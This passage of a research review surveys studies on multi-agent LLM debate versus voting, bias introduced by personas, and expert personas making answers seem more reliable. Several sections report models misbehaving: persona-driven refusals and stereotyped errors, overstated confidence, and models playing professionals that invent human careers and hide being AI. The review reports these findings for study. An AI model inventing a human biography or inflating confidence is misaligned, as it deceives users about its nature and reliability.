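The model's weak point is its assumption that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lets them differ. Let $a$ be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in one round, and $b$ the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If a share $p$ of agents is right before the round, the expected change is

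$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

The first round of debate raises accuracy only if the agents' initial accuracy $p$ is below $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the share of wrong agents that debate corrects and $b$ is the share of right agents that it misleads. If debate corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy would gain six percentage points in that round, and agents that start at 85% would lose four. Whether the same protocol helps on a given test could therefore depend on how accurate the agents already are on it.

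Ferreira and colleagues found that right answers were somewhat more persuasive than wrong ones. Agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Teams of identical models overturned 42.9% of the wrong majorities they started with, and teams of different models overturned 63.7%.

But extra votes also overturn wrong majorities. In the example with $p = 0.6$, when the majority of three answers is wrong, adding six more independent answers makes the majority of all nine right about 49% of the time. So a high rate of repair does not show that discussion works better than using the same compute for more independent answers.

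Nearly all the improvement came from the first exchange. Across ten mixed teams, average accuracy was 84.6% before the agents read each other's answers, 87.2% after one exchange, and between 87.0% and 87.5% in the three rounds after that. Debates can probably stop after two rounds.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Debate can also replace useful disagreement with agreement on a wrong answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All five ended on the same wrong answer in 16.4% of cases, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Someone who trusted unanimous answers would therefore be misled far more often after a debate.

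The debates scored 56.7% and a vote among 16 answers scored 58.1%, a difference within the noise, but the vote used fewer tokens. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced each peer's message with one about an unrelated question, accuracy was still 55.0%. The real arguments therefore raised accuracy by at most a few points.

Du and colleagues had already noticed that their agents were "agreeable" and that debates sometimes ended with every agent confidently affirming a wrong answer. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

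Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, studied this tendency in teams of ten identical agents without roles, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the worst case, agents adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time. The rate was already high when each agent saw only two others. In a control condition, agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Debate was no more accurate than the control and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

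The majority is often right, so following it does harm only when an agent gives up a correct answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that, in the worst case, teams missed 32.3% of questions even though at least one agent had produced the right answer. They attribute this to conformity, but with ten agents, some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, which also inflate the scores of oracle personas.

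Newer models may be less easily swayed, at least on matters of opinion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees that included GPT-5.6 models discuss 50 political and social questions. Members strongly agreed with one another in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet they finished with the option they had first chosen in 92% to 97% of comparisons. These questions have no correct answers, so the study doesn't show whether debate affects accuracy.

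### What role labels add

Ferreira and colleagues tested debates between personas with unconventional reasoning styles, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. For each model, they chose the three personas that differed most in the model's internal representation. These teams scored below plain debate on every task. On GSM8K, they wrote nine answers but beat a single answer by only 0.6 points.

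The researchers then tested whether variety among the personas had caused the loss, using ten more teams per model that ranged from nearly identical personas to very different ones. Teams with the most similar personas did worst, scoring 4.3 points below plain debate on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. More varied teams recovered part of the loss. So adopting a persona seems to have caused the loss, and variety slightly reduced it.

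Ministral 3 8B accounts for some of the average loss on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy fell from 72% to 39% when its agents had the most varied personas. Without that model, the average loss would be 3.1 points instead of 4.4. The researchers did not test a vote among persona answers without discussion, so the harm could have come from the first answers or from the discussion.

Experts relevant to school maths might do better at it than a Zen master. Choi and colleagues tested occupational roles on Qwen2.5-7B. The team for GSM8K consisted of a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist, a programmer and a general assistant, while the team for a medical exam included a doctor and a psychologist. The table compares accuracy, in per cent, with and without these roles. "Best debate" is the highest score among the nine designs.

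| Method | GSM8K, no roles | GSM8K, roles | Medicine, no roles | Medicine, roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer (average) | 87.1 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| Best debate | 90.3 | 89.0 | 81.6 | 84.2 |
| Vote before any debate | 94.0 | 93.7 | 79.4 | 82.4 |

Roles did not help with maths, where even the best debate trailed the vote by almost five points. In medicine, both the vote and the best debate scored about three points higher with roles, and the debate beat the vote by five of the exam's 272 questions. The best of nine designs could easily get a lead of that size by luck, but the result is a hint that relevant roles may help in some fields.

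Du and colleagues saw a similar gain when agents playing a professor, a doctor and a mathematician debated MMLU questions. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.2%.

### What different models add

When each role is given to a different model, the agents differ in knowledge as well as in role. Ferreira and colleagues had teams of three different models debate for three rounds, and compared the results with a vote among nine answers from the same three models. Across 80 teams, debate scored 88.4% and the vote scored 89.4%. The vote also scored higher on a second set of questions, by a similar margin.

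Mixing models still helped. Some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by ten points or more on knowledge questions. Among the cases where debate achieved this, the average gain was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with a plain vote, so the benefit came from having several models, and discussion slightly reduced it. The exception was teams of three strong models, where debate beat the vote by 0.4 points.

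Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a better case for roles in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, where they choose which model fills each role. The roles are functions, not professions. In one system, the first agent argues for an answer, the second argues against it and the third decides. In the other, the agents use different reasoning methods, such as writing a program.

Before each debate, Claude 3.5, Amazon's Nova Premier and Mistral's Pixtral each attempt every role. The three models then score one another's attempts, and the highest scorer gets the role for that question. In one attempt at the opponent role, a model agreed with the wrong answer it was supposed to attack and scored 2, while another found the error and scored 5.

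On 448 graduate-level science questions, carefully choosing a model for each role raised accuracy from 54.2% with Claude in every role to 59.2% in the first system, and from 58.9% to 66.3% in the second. Assigning the models at random gave 50.7% to 55.6% in the first system and 53.6% to 60.3% in the second, so the choice evidently mattered.

With three models and three roles, however, the tryouts require nine attempts and 27 scores before the debate begins. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with fixed and random assignments, but not with a vote among the three models that uses the same amount of computation. The scorers also judge whether an attempt's reasoning is correct, so part of the gain may come from picking out good answers before the debate.

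### Where debate came out ahead

The main evidence that debate can beat a vote with similar computation comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* by Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026). They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, allowing each method up to about 20 times the computation of one answer. They also tested mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model answer, other copies read all the answers and write new ones, and a last copy writes the final answer.

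| Method (best set-up) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One answer with chain of thought | 64.3 |
| Vote among independent answers | 68.7 |
| Debate | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 71.4 |

Different roles cannot explain these gains, because every copy had the same role, an expert in reasoning. The smaller gain might be due to luck. If debate and voting disagree about the right answer on 15% of the questions, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.4 points. Debate's 1.3-point lead is well within that margin, and the 2.7-point lead for mixture-of-agents is just outside it. Each figure also comes from the best of several set-ups tried on the same questions.

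Wunderlich and colleagues also measured cost as estimated running time, which favors debate more than the other studies' measures did. A graphics processor can read a long passage much faster than it can write one, so rereading other agents' answers adds little to the running time but much more to the token count. Running time is the more useful measure for someone who owns the hardware, and token count for someone who pays by the token.

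Model size may also matter. Using the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, also on MMLU-Pro, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below a vote that used as many tokens. A larger model is probably better at recognising which of several arguments is right. None of these accuracy tests includes the strongest models of 2026, so the advantage might grow with those models, or disappear because they make fewer mistakes to correct.

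Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined the published results of nine studies, including those by Choi and colleagues and by Wunderlich and colleagues. Some results allowed a multi-agent system to be compared with both a single answer and a method that combines several answers, such as a vote. In these comparisons, the multi-agent system beat the single answer 123 times, but in 53 of those cases it did not beat the combined method. The study by Wunderlich and colleagues was the only one of the nine in which multi-agent systems did better on average than the combined methods. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of debate, so they are not a fair sample of the literature.

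### How the limits on length affect the result

A limit on output length can determine which method is more accurate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) limited each method to 960 output tokens per question on GSM8K and on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Test and model | One answer | Vote among three | Debate |
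|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

No method won in every case. Debate did very badly on GSM8K with Llama, perhaps because the researchers had to divide the 960-token limit among seven messages, leaving only 192 tokens for each agent's opening solution. Debate won on MuSiQue with Llama, but the comparison there favoured it because, under the same limit, the debates typically used more than 400 tokens and the votes not much more than 100 at most.

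On MuSiQue, debate helped Llama most when its three votes all differed. In those 74 cases, debate raised accuracy from 16% to 35% and replaced only two correct votes with wrong answers. Debating only in such cases beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, though both gains could be due to chance.

Disagreement would not identify every question worth debating. In 31 of the 47 cases where debate corrected Llama's vote, at least two of the three votes had agreed. (The paper's summary describes these 66% as unanimous votes, but its results table implies that only 17 of the 47, or 36%, were unanimous.)

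Ferreira and colleagues found two technical faults whose effect could have been mistaken for a finding about debate. Some reasoning models wrote so much that the debate filled all the space available for text. The agents then returned empty answers, which the software marked wrong. Debate appeared to trail the vote by 1.8 points before the researchers corrected this, and was level with it afterwards.

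The other fault favoured debate. On GPQA Diamond, a wrong setting cut off some models mid-reasoning, and only debating agents could recover, by reading a peer's finished answer. Debate therefore led by about three points at first. With the setting fixed, debate scored 54.3% and the vote among independent agents scored 54.9%.

### When agents know different things

In almost all these experiments, every agent gets the same question and no other information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that messages between such agents cannot add information about the answer. They can only prompt more thinking, which independent answers also provide. Discussion can help more when each agent has different evidence, when an outside tool such as a program's test suite can check proposed corrections, or when the agents run on models that make different mistakes.

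To test the first case, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B different parts of the evidence for choosing among four candidates. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong candidate. Debate led to the right one 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among 30 separate answers that used almost the same amount of compute. But guessing would have scored 25%, and debates that used messages from unrelated questions scored 24.8%. The agents mostly repeated the shared evidence, and every agent mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6% of cases. A single copy that received all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time, with about a thirtieth of the tokens.

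## Do personas bring bias into a model's reasoning?

Human writing is full of stereotypes about what different people know and think. A model given a persona may reproduce those stereotypes, even when they have nothing to do with the question. In 2023, this could lower GPT-3.5's score by a third. Later models' scores on exam questions differ much less between personas, but a persona can still change how these models evaluate evidence.

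### Nineteen identities and 24 tests

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave models 19 social identities, such as "a physically-disabled person", "a Jewish person" and "a lifelong Republican". The models took 24 tests, covering 22 subjects from MMLU, sport and Python programming. The identities have no bearing on the correct answers. They tested four models, GPT-3.5 most fully, with each of its results based on nine runs (three for each of three wordings of the persona prompt).

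The baseline was the persona "a human", which scored about the same as no persona. Compared with it, 80% of the identities significantly lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on at least one test. The physically disabled persona scored 33% lower on average than the able-bodied one (for example, 40% instead of 60%). The drops often followed stereotypes. The religious persona lost 69% of its accuracy in college chemistry but only 11% in world history. Playing a man, a woman or a white person made no significant difference to overall accuracy.

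The wording of the prompts may explain part of this. One prompt told GPT-3.5 to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which invites a model to guess what the person cannot do. Still, the guesses came from GPT-3.5, even though it denied any connection between disability and mathematical ability when the researchers asked it directly.

GPT-4-Turbo did better, showing bias in five of 12 personas (42%) in a single run of one prompt. But that figure counts differences in overall accuracy, while the 80% for GPT-3.5 counts a drop on any one test, so the two percentages don't show how much less biased GPT-4-Turbo was. Newer versions didn't always improve, since the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 lost more accuracy than the June version. All 12 personas tested on the November version scored significantly below "a human".

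### Refusals and silent errors

Open refusals made up 58% of the physically disabled persona's errors. In one, GPT-3.5 wrote, "As a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform complex mathematical calculations." Refusals made up 49% of the religious persona's errors, but less than 11% of errors for the personas based on race, gender or politics.

To look for less obvious harm, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions that both had answered, and still found large gaps. GPT-3.5 scored 39% lower in college mathematics as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter, although the exact size of this gap is uncertain because the comparison used one run of a 99-question test. Such errors are a bigger problem for users than refusals, because a user can see a refusal and ask again but has no reason to suspect that the persona caused a confident wrong answer.

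### Telling the model not to stereotype

Gupta and colleagues then added instructions meant to remove the bias. For each pair of personas, the table shows how far GPT-3.5's accuracy as the first fell below its accuracy as the second, as a relative percentage averaged over four tests. If they tried several wordings of an instruction, the table shows one.

| Addition to the prompt | Disabled and able-bodied | Religious and atheist |
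|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 53 |
| Don't refuse to answer | 48 | 51 |
| Make no stereotypical assumptions | 35 | 40 |
| The role is as able as any human | 25 | 54 |
| The person "is an expert in the subject" | 50 | 20 |
| A matching profession, such as "historian" | 6 | 1 |

The instruction against stereotypes had inconsistent effects. It cut the disability gap in college mathematics from 38% to 6%, but the gap in physics grew from 26% to 33%. It probably did so little partly because the same prompt called it "critical" to stay true to the role's characteristics, which would conflict with the instruction if GPT-3.5 treated poor mathematics as one of them. Telling the model not to refuse has a further limit, since it can make the model attempt an answer without making the answer any better.

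Naming a profession worked far better. A "physically-disabled historian" scored almost as well in history as an "able-bodied historian", probably because the job title specifies an ability that the model would otherwise have inferred from the disability. This is encouraging for expert prompts, which usually name a profession. But the test compared the two historians only with each other, and it used an outdated model. Gupta and colleagues also point out that the method requires knowing in advance which expertise a task needs.

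### The exam gap in later models

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) found almost no such effect on MMLU in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, a paper from a workshop on gender bias. They gave four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, prompts such as "You are a female" and "You are a migrant", and asked 100 questions in each of 18 subjects. Of 720 comparisons between personas, five showed a significant difference, which could easily have happened by chance, and only two did after correction for the number of comparisons.

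This conflicts with *Bias Runs Deep* less than it seems to. The workshop study didn't test disabled, religious or political personas, the groups that included the worst-affected personas in GPT-3.5. Its prompts didn't ask the models to imitate anyone's abilities, and they allowed only a single letter as the answer, so a model couldn't give an excuse for not answering. With 100 questions per subject, the margin of error is about six points if 10% of answers change, so the study would have detected a collapse like GPT-3.5's but not a loss of two or three points in one subject.

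The same models showed clearer bias in other tasks. When users asked whether their answer to an exam question was correct, the models accepted women's answers, including wrong ones, more often than men's in every comparison where the sexes differed significantly. When users asked what salary to request for a job in Denver, the advice differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between personas, and women often got lower figures than men. A "male Asian expatriate" got a significantly higher figure than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons.

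In both tasks, the identity belonged to the user, and the model was not given a persona. The results show that models still treat people differently based on identity, but not that a model given a woman's persona reasons differently. They also don't show that bias has shifted from exam answers to salary advice, because older models may have given skewed salary advice too.

### Less refusal, but bias that is harder to measure

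Open refusal has become rarer in some families of models but more common in others. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 small and medium-sized open models with 15 identities. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. Personas accounted for only about 12 percentage points of Llama 2's refusal rate. In Google's Gemma family, refusals rose from 0.2% in the first-generation 7B model to 13% in the second-generation 9B model, and personas caused nearly all of the 9B model's refusals.

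Current models can also refuse because of the profession they are asked to play, as Claude Opus sometimes did as a research librarian in the coding trial by Salomon and colleagues. GPT-3.5 behaved similarly when it played a disabled person, though that stereotype was social rather than occupational.

Identity can also show up in a model's reasoning without consistently lowering its accuracy. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* tested 18 demographic personas that described the programmer the model was helping. Up to 70% of the models' reasoning traces mentioned nationality, experience or other traits, although these were irrelevant to the programming problems. With these descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1.5 percentage points fewer problems on average, but GPT-OSS-120B solved more.

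Tests that state an identity openly may understate bias. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) has 13 models make decisions about people whose demographic details are either stated or hidden in a puzzle. It reports that decisions shifted when the models had to work the details out, even counting only cases where they did so correctly. Models may have learned to be careful on familiar fairness tests, and may be less careful when they have to infer the same information.

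The average effect of a demographic detail may still be small. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) found that changing such a detail altered the decisions of 11 models 2.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% for cues about authority. Together, these studies suggest that crude stereotypes about ability have weakened since 2023. They provide less evidence about disability and religion, which affected GPT-3.5 most.

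### Roles that lean towards a conclusion

An expert role may affect a model's conclusions more than its ability to answer. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people interpret evidence in a way that favours a conclusion they already want. The equivalent in a model would be interpreting evidence differently because of its assigned role, even when the prompt asks for a neutral reading.

In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,575 financial reports from large American companies. Twelve models read passages from each report and gave two scores between −1 (pessimistic) and +1 (optimistic). One score was for a neutral reading of the evidence, and the other could reflect an investor's goals. The models' roles included a short seller, who profits when a share price falls, and a long-only investor, who buys shares hoping they will rise.

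The role moved the neutral score by an average of 0.20, although it should not have affected it. That average covers only the four roles with the strongest effects, so a typical role would move the score less. When every role received the same passages, 69% of the shift remained, so most of it did not come from the software searching for different passages for each role.

One example is a Coca-Cola report from October 2023, which the researchers chose because the two investors disagreed about it more than about any other. It lists $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, and a tax dispute that could cost $5.6 billion. Given the same eight passages, the model playing the long-only investor scored the evidence +0.20, called the tax risk manageable and recommended buying. As the short seller, it scored the evidence −0.30, called the tax risk a major red flag and recommended selling.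 The gap had been 1.20 when each role had its own passages, so in this case the choice of passages mattered more than the interpretation. (The paper draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures.)

Such a report has no correct score, so a role that raises or lowers the score isn't necessarily causing an error. The ranking of companies was still useful for eight of the nine investor roles, since the companies that the models scored highest did better over the following year than those they scored lowest.

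Asaad and colleagues removed much of the slant by keeping the model as a neutral analyst and describing the investor as its user, for example as someone worried about losses. For the short seller, this typically cut the shift by 73%. It helped much less in a smaller test on medical research with one model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The roles of clinician, insurer and patient advocate moved the score from neutral by 0.10 to 0.14, and describing them as users typically reduced this shift by only 11%. Legal roles moved the score for court opinions by 0.03 or less, perhaps because court opinions already contain arguments for their conclusions.

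A legal study found slanted summaries, but the slant was partly written into the prompts. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 summarise 200 Swiss court decisions in different legal roles. Another model scored each summary for biased omissions, from 0 to 10. Summaries written as a judge averaged 6.5 and those written as an attorney about 7.0. The attorney prompts included instructions to present arguments for a client and rebut the other side, so o1 was largely following instructions. Summaries written as a prosecutor, with instructions to consider evidence on both sides, averaged only 0.15 above the judge summaries.

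Political personas can also introduce bias that an accuracy score doesn't show. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models classify harmful posts while playing people with extreme political views. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the models tended to defend their persona's side and play down harm directed at the other. Similarly, two moderators who each make ten mistakes in 100 posts are both 90% accurate, even if one wrongly removes only left-wing posts and the other only right-wing posts.

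Models without personas seem less prone to the human form of motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments on ten models, and none of the models closely followed the human pattern of responses. This is only weak support for the idea that personas introduce the bias, because the tasks differed from those above and several models declined to answer too often for a full comparison.

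### What comes along with an expert

A real expert has a nationality, a gender, an era and usually a school of thought, and a model may give an invented expert these too. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) notes that when a prompt leaves out traits, models fill them in from a default persona, which differs from model to model. When a model invents the whole person, as in some simulated panels, it may add its own stereotypes. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) rated GPT-5's bias in inventing people as very high on nine of 16 dimensions, and GPT-4o's as very high on one.

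The evidence that these traits affect an expert persona's reasoning is mostly indirect. It is strongest for a school of thought, because models given different investor or medical roles interpreted the same evidence differently. An economist persona might similarly bias a model's answers towards one theory of inflation without the user being told. *Prompting for Policy* (2025), a study of economic forecasting, excluded one persona partly because its description presented central banks as a major obstacle to growth. A user who writes only "You are a leading economist" has no description to check for such views.

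The expert's era can also matter, as with the simulated Darwin who denied knowing about DNA. The case that gender and nationality matter is weaker. They made little difference on exams in the workshop study, and the result for the disabled historian persona suggests that a stated profession can override a stereotype about ability. It might not override a stereotype about opinions, and *Bias Runs Deep* did not test whether it does.

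An experiment could separate these influences by giving a model the same evidence and asking it to play several versions of one expert. For a question about interest rates, the versions might be an economist, a Keynesian economist and a monetarist economist, each tested with names that suggest different genders and nationalities. The researchers would need several names for each gender and nationality, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that even an irrelevant name can change accuracy. If the Keynesian and the monetarist interpret the evidence differently, comparing their answers with the plain economist's would show which school the model assumes when the user doesn't name one.

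## Does an expert persona make answers seem more reliable than they are?

Someone who asks a simulated economist about inflation usually can't check the answer, so they judge it partly by how it reads. Expert personas change how answers read far more than they change accuracy, so they can make an answer more convincing without making it more likely to be right.

### More depth, less clarity, similar accuracy

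*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, the study that tried to match an expert role to each of 1,140 open-ended questions, separates these effects by scoring several qualities of GPT-4o mini's answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers on a five-point scale without being told which prompt had produced each one.

| Prompt | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
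| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.69 |
| Generic expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.63 |
| One of 38 roles, closest in meaning | 3.90 | 4.51 | 3.99 | 4.78 |
| One of 38 roles, picked by a second model | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.81 |

With the best method of choosing a role, answers scored 0.29 points higher for depth and 0.35 lower for clarity, while accuracy hardly changed. The overall average doesn't show either change, because it was nearly the same without a role (4.39) as with one (4.38).

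Part of the loss in clarity comes from the model following instructions, because the researchers wrote the 38 role prompts to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology. But the generic prompts, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", produced about two thirds of the gain in depth and half of the loss in clarity.

Roles did best on requests for advice, for example from someone whose chest pain got worse on the stairs. There, the best role prompt scored 0.03 points higher than the plain prompt on average. On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, the plain prompt scored 0.12 points higher. Roles scored about 0.06 points higher in medicine and psychology, while the plain prompt scored higher in finance, law, science and technology. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* suggests that people seeking advice benefit from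 caution and structure, while people seeking an explanation need plain language. These differences are all small, and the researchers wrote the questions themselves instead of collecting them from users.

### Why a model judge may overrate the expert

Answers written in a role were longer and had more caveats and technical terms. A judge can easily see those features but needs medical knowledge to check a medical claim. Suppose one answer about chest pain says to see a doctor today, and another gives the same advice but adds a paragraph on angina and blood tests. The second looks more expert, even if the extra paragraph contains a mistake or makes the urgent advice harder to find.

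The researchers acknowledge that their judge may give higher scores for length, structure and professional vocabulary. The same bias may also have affected the style gains that a model judge gave some personas on MT-Bench, and the accuracy scores in this study, which Claude gave without an answer key. The finding that accuracy stayed flat is believable mainly because the larger trials with answer keys had much the same result.

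The safety scores are the best evidence in this study that expert framing helps users. The best role prompt raised them from 4.69 to 4.81. A patient who learns which symptoms need an ambulance is better off even if the rest of the answer is no more accurate. However, the generic expert prompt scored slightly below the plain one for safety, so the extra caution may have come from the detailed role descriptions. If so, a user could get it by asking directly for warning signs and risks.

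### Higher confidence, same score

A persona can also change how sure a model claims to be. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models estimated how many questions they could answer correctly in sets of ten science questions, and answered the questions in a separate step. They did this as themselves and as an expert, a layman and a randomly chosen person.

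The researchers compared each persona's overconfidence with the model's own:

$$(C_{\text{persona}} - A_{\text{persona}}) - (C_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{self}})$$

Here $C$ is the predicted score and $A$ is the actual score. If a model predicts 6 and gets 5 as itself, then predicts 9 and gets 5 as an expert, it is overconfident by $4 - 1 = 3$ more questions as an expert. This difference was clearly positive for all three models as experts and negative as laymen, although their accuracy stayed about the same.

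A user needs to know how often the model is right, but the estimate describes how well the imagined expert would do. The models' answers were correct in a sense, because a real expert would expect a higher score than a layman.

Models are overconfident even without an expert persona, and the persona adds to the problem. On 100 difficult factual questions, GPT-4o with no persona gave an average confidence of 87% and got 31% right. When the researchers asked for its confidence separately from its answers, the average fell to 25%, much closer to its 36% accuracy in that test. But *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) found that a highly neurotic personality reduced overconfidence in all but one of the models. These studies measured confidence as a number, so they don't show how often an expert persona leads a model to leave out words like "probably".

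### Invented careers

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025, revised 2026), Diep asked 16 open models with expert personas where their knowledge came from, as a sensible user might. One prompt told the model it was "a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience" at top medical centres. Three others described a financial adviser, a restaurant owner and a classical musician.

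Each conversation had four questions, starting with "How did you acquire your knowledge and expertise?" None of them asked directly whether the speaker was an AI. A model judged whether each answer revealed that the speaker was an AI, for instance by mentioning training data. Its labels matched Diep's on 168 of 177 answers.

The models disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of answers when given no persona or an AI assistant persona, but in an average of 36.2% when given a professional persona.

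| Persona | Disclosed in first answer (%) | Disclosed across all four answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial adviser | 35.4 | 60.1 |
| Restaurant owner | 0.6 | 34.3 |
| Classical musician | 1.2 | 26.5 |
| Neurosurgeon | 3.8 | 24.0 |

The first column probably matters more to users, who may ask about credentials only once. Later questions, such as how the model knew its explanations of itself were accurate, made disclosure more likely.

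As the neurosurgeon, Llama 4 Scout gave answers that claimed a background of medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. In 49 of 50 conversations, it never disclosed that it was an AI. Its answers did mention the limits of its knowledge, so an answer can sound modest and still include a false biography. By contrast, one version of Qwen3 235B, as a financial adviser, disclosed that it was an AI in all four answers in 47 of 50 conversations.

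Averaged over the four personas, disclosure rates ranged from 2.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 74.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Model size was a poor predictor of the rate, which was only 17.6% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with as many parameters as V3.

The prompts gave these models human careers, so the models were following instructions. The wording may also explain some of the gap between professions. The prompts describe the neurosurgeon as renowned, with 25 years of experience, but describe the financial adviser only as having helped hundreds of clients. Diep did not test closed models or whether users believed the biographies.

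### Permission to answer honestly

In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon persona and changed a few words of the prompt.

| Change to the neurosurgeon prompt | Answers that disclosed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7 |
| "Always prioritize honesty." | 26.2 |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly." | 66.6 |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4 |

The specific permission increased disclosure far more than the general appeal to honesty did, without removing the role. Most of the models could evidently disclose while playing a surgeon, but the general appeal didn't lead them to do so. Describing the role as roleplay made disclosure rarer, perhaps because it implied that the models should stay in character.

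The permission affected models very differently. It raised disclosure from 0.5% to 90% in Mistral Small 3.2, made almost no difference in two Gemma models, and lowered it from 13.5% to 5.5% in Llama 4 Scout. A developer who adds this sentence to a medical chatbot would need to test it on the model they use.

### Do people trust advice more when it sounds expert?

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) tests the effect of sounding like an expert separately from the effect of being labelled as one. The researchers had GPT-5.3 Instant write advice on eight financial decisions, such as how to pay off a debt. They then rewrote it by hand, once in the style of a certified financial planner and once in the style of an online forum, keeping the same facts, figures and recommendation. The 285 American participants saw the advice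 with a correct source label, a false one or none.

Even without labels, participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on eight of ten measures, including trust and willingness to follow the advice. The largest difference, in how well the advice seemed to fit the situation, was 0.6 standard deviations. When participants later ranked all three styles side by side, 47% put the planner's first and 24% the AI's. Only 7% said the displayed source had influenced their ranking.

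The label itself had a smaller effect. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), the same researchers' fuller analysis of what appears to be the same experiment, found that an expert label raised the source's perceived knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations and willingness to follow the advice by 0.21, compared with no label. The increase in trust was not statistically significant. The label may have helped the AI-style text more than the others. With a false expert label, that text's ratings for quality and fit were 0.47 standard deviations higher than with no label, but the comparison was exploratory and the groups were small.

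The preference for the planner's style may be partly deserved, because it included trade-offs and long-term consequences. But participants also considered it safer than the AI's style, though they didn't think it acknowledged risks any better. A persona that reproduced this style could presumably gain the same extra trust even if its recommendation was unsound. The experiment can't confirm that, because a person wrote the planner's version and the researchers had checked the advice for accuracy.

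### Would people accept more wrong answers?

An experiment would need to include wrong answers to show that an expert persona misleads people. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) came close to such an experiment in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They showed 100 people a mix of doctors' answers, accurate GPT-3 answers and inaccurate GPT-3 answers. They randomly assigned each participant to be told that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI.

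The doctor label increased trust in GPT-3's accurate answers but had no detectable effect on trust in the inaccurate ones. This difference may well be chance, because each combination of label and answer type received only about 110 ratings. People probably weren't reserving their extra trust for accurate answers, because they had trouble spotting inaccurate ones. In another experiment in the same study, people who saw no labels judged 87% of the inaccurate answers to be valid, compared with 81% of the real doctors' answers. The label also implied that the answer came from a human doctor, so a chatbot that openly plays a doctor might have less effect on trust.

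Studies suggest that people trust a chatbot more when it has a medical manner. In the small study *Applying the Persona of User's Family Member and the Doctor* (2021), participants trusted a health chatbot most when it took the persona of their own doctor. One said that "more faith goes to an expert-like chatbot", even though the content was basically the same.

People's expectations of doctors can also conflict with good advice. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), participants in urban India often interpreted advice to rest as doing nothing. One found a chatbot called Max more like a doctor because it prescribed something with "a big medicine name". Another found Verity less believable because it offered patients more options. A persona that imitates the doctors these patients know might please them by recommending a drug they don't need.

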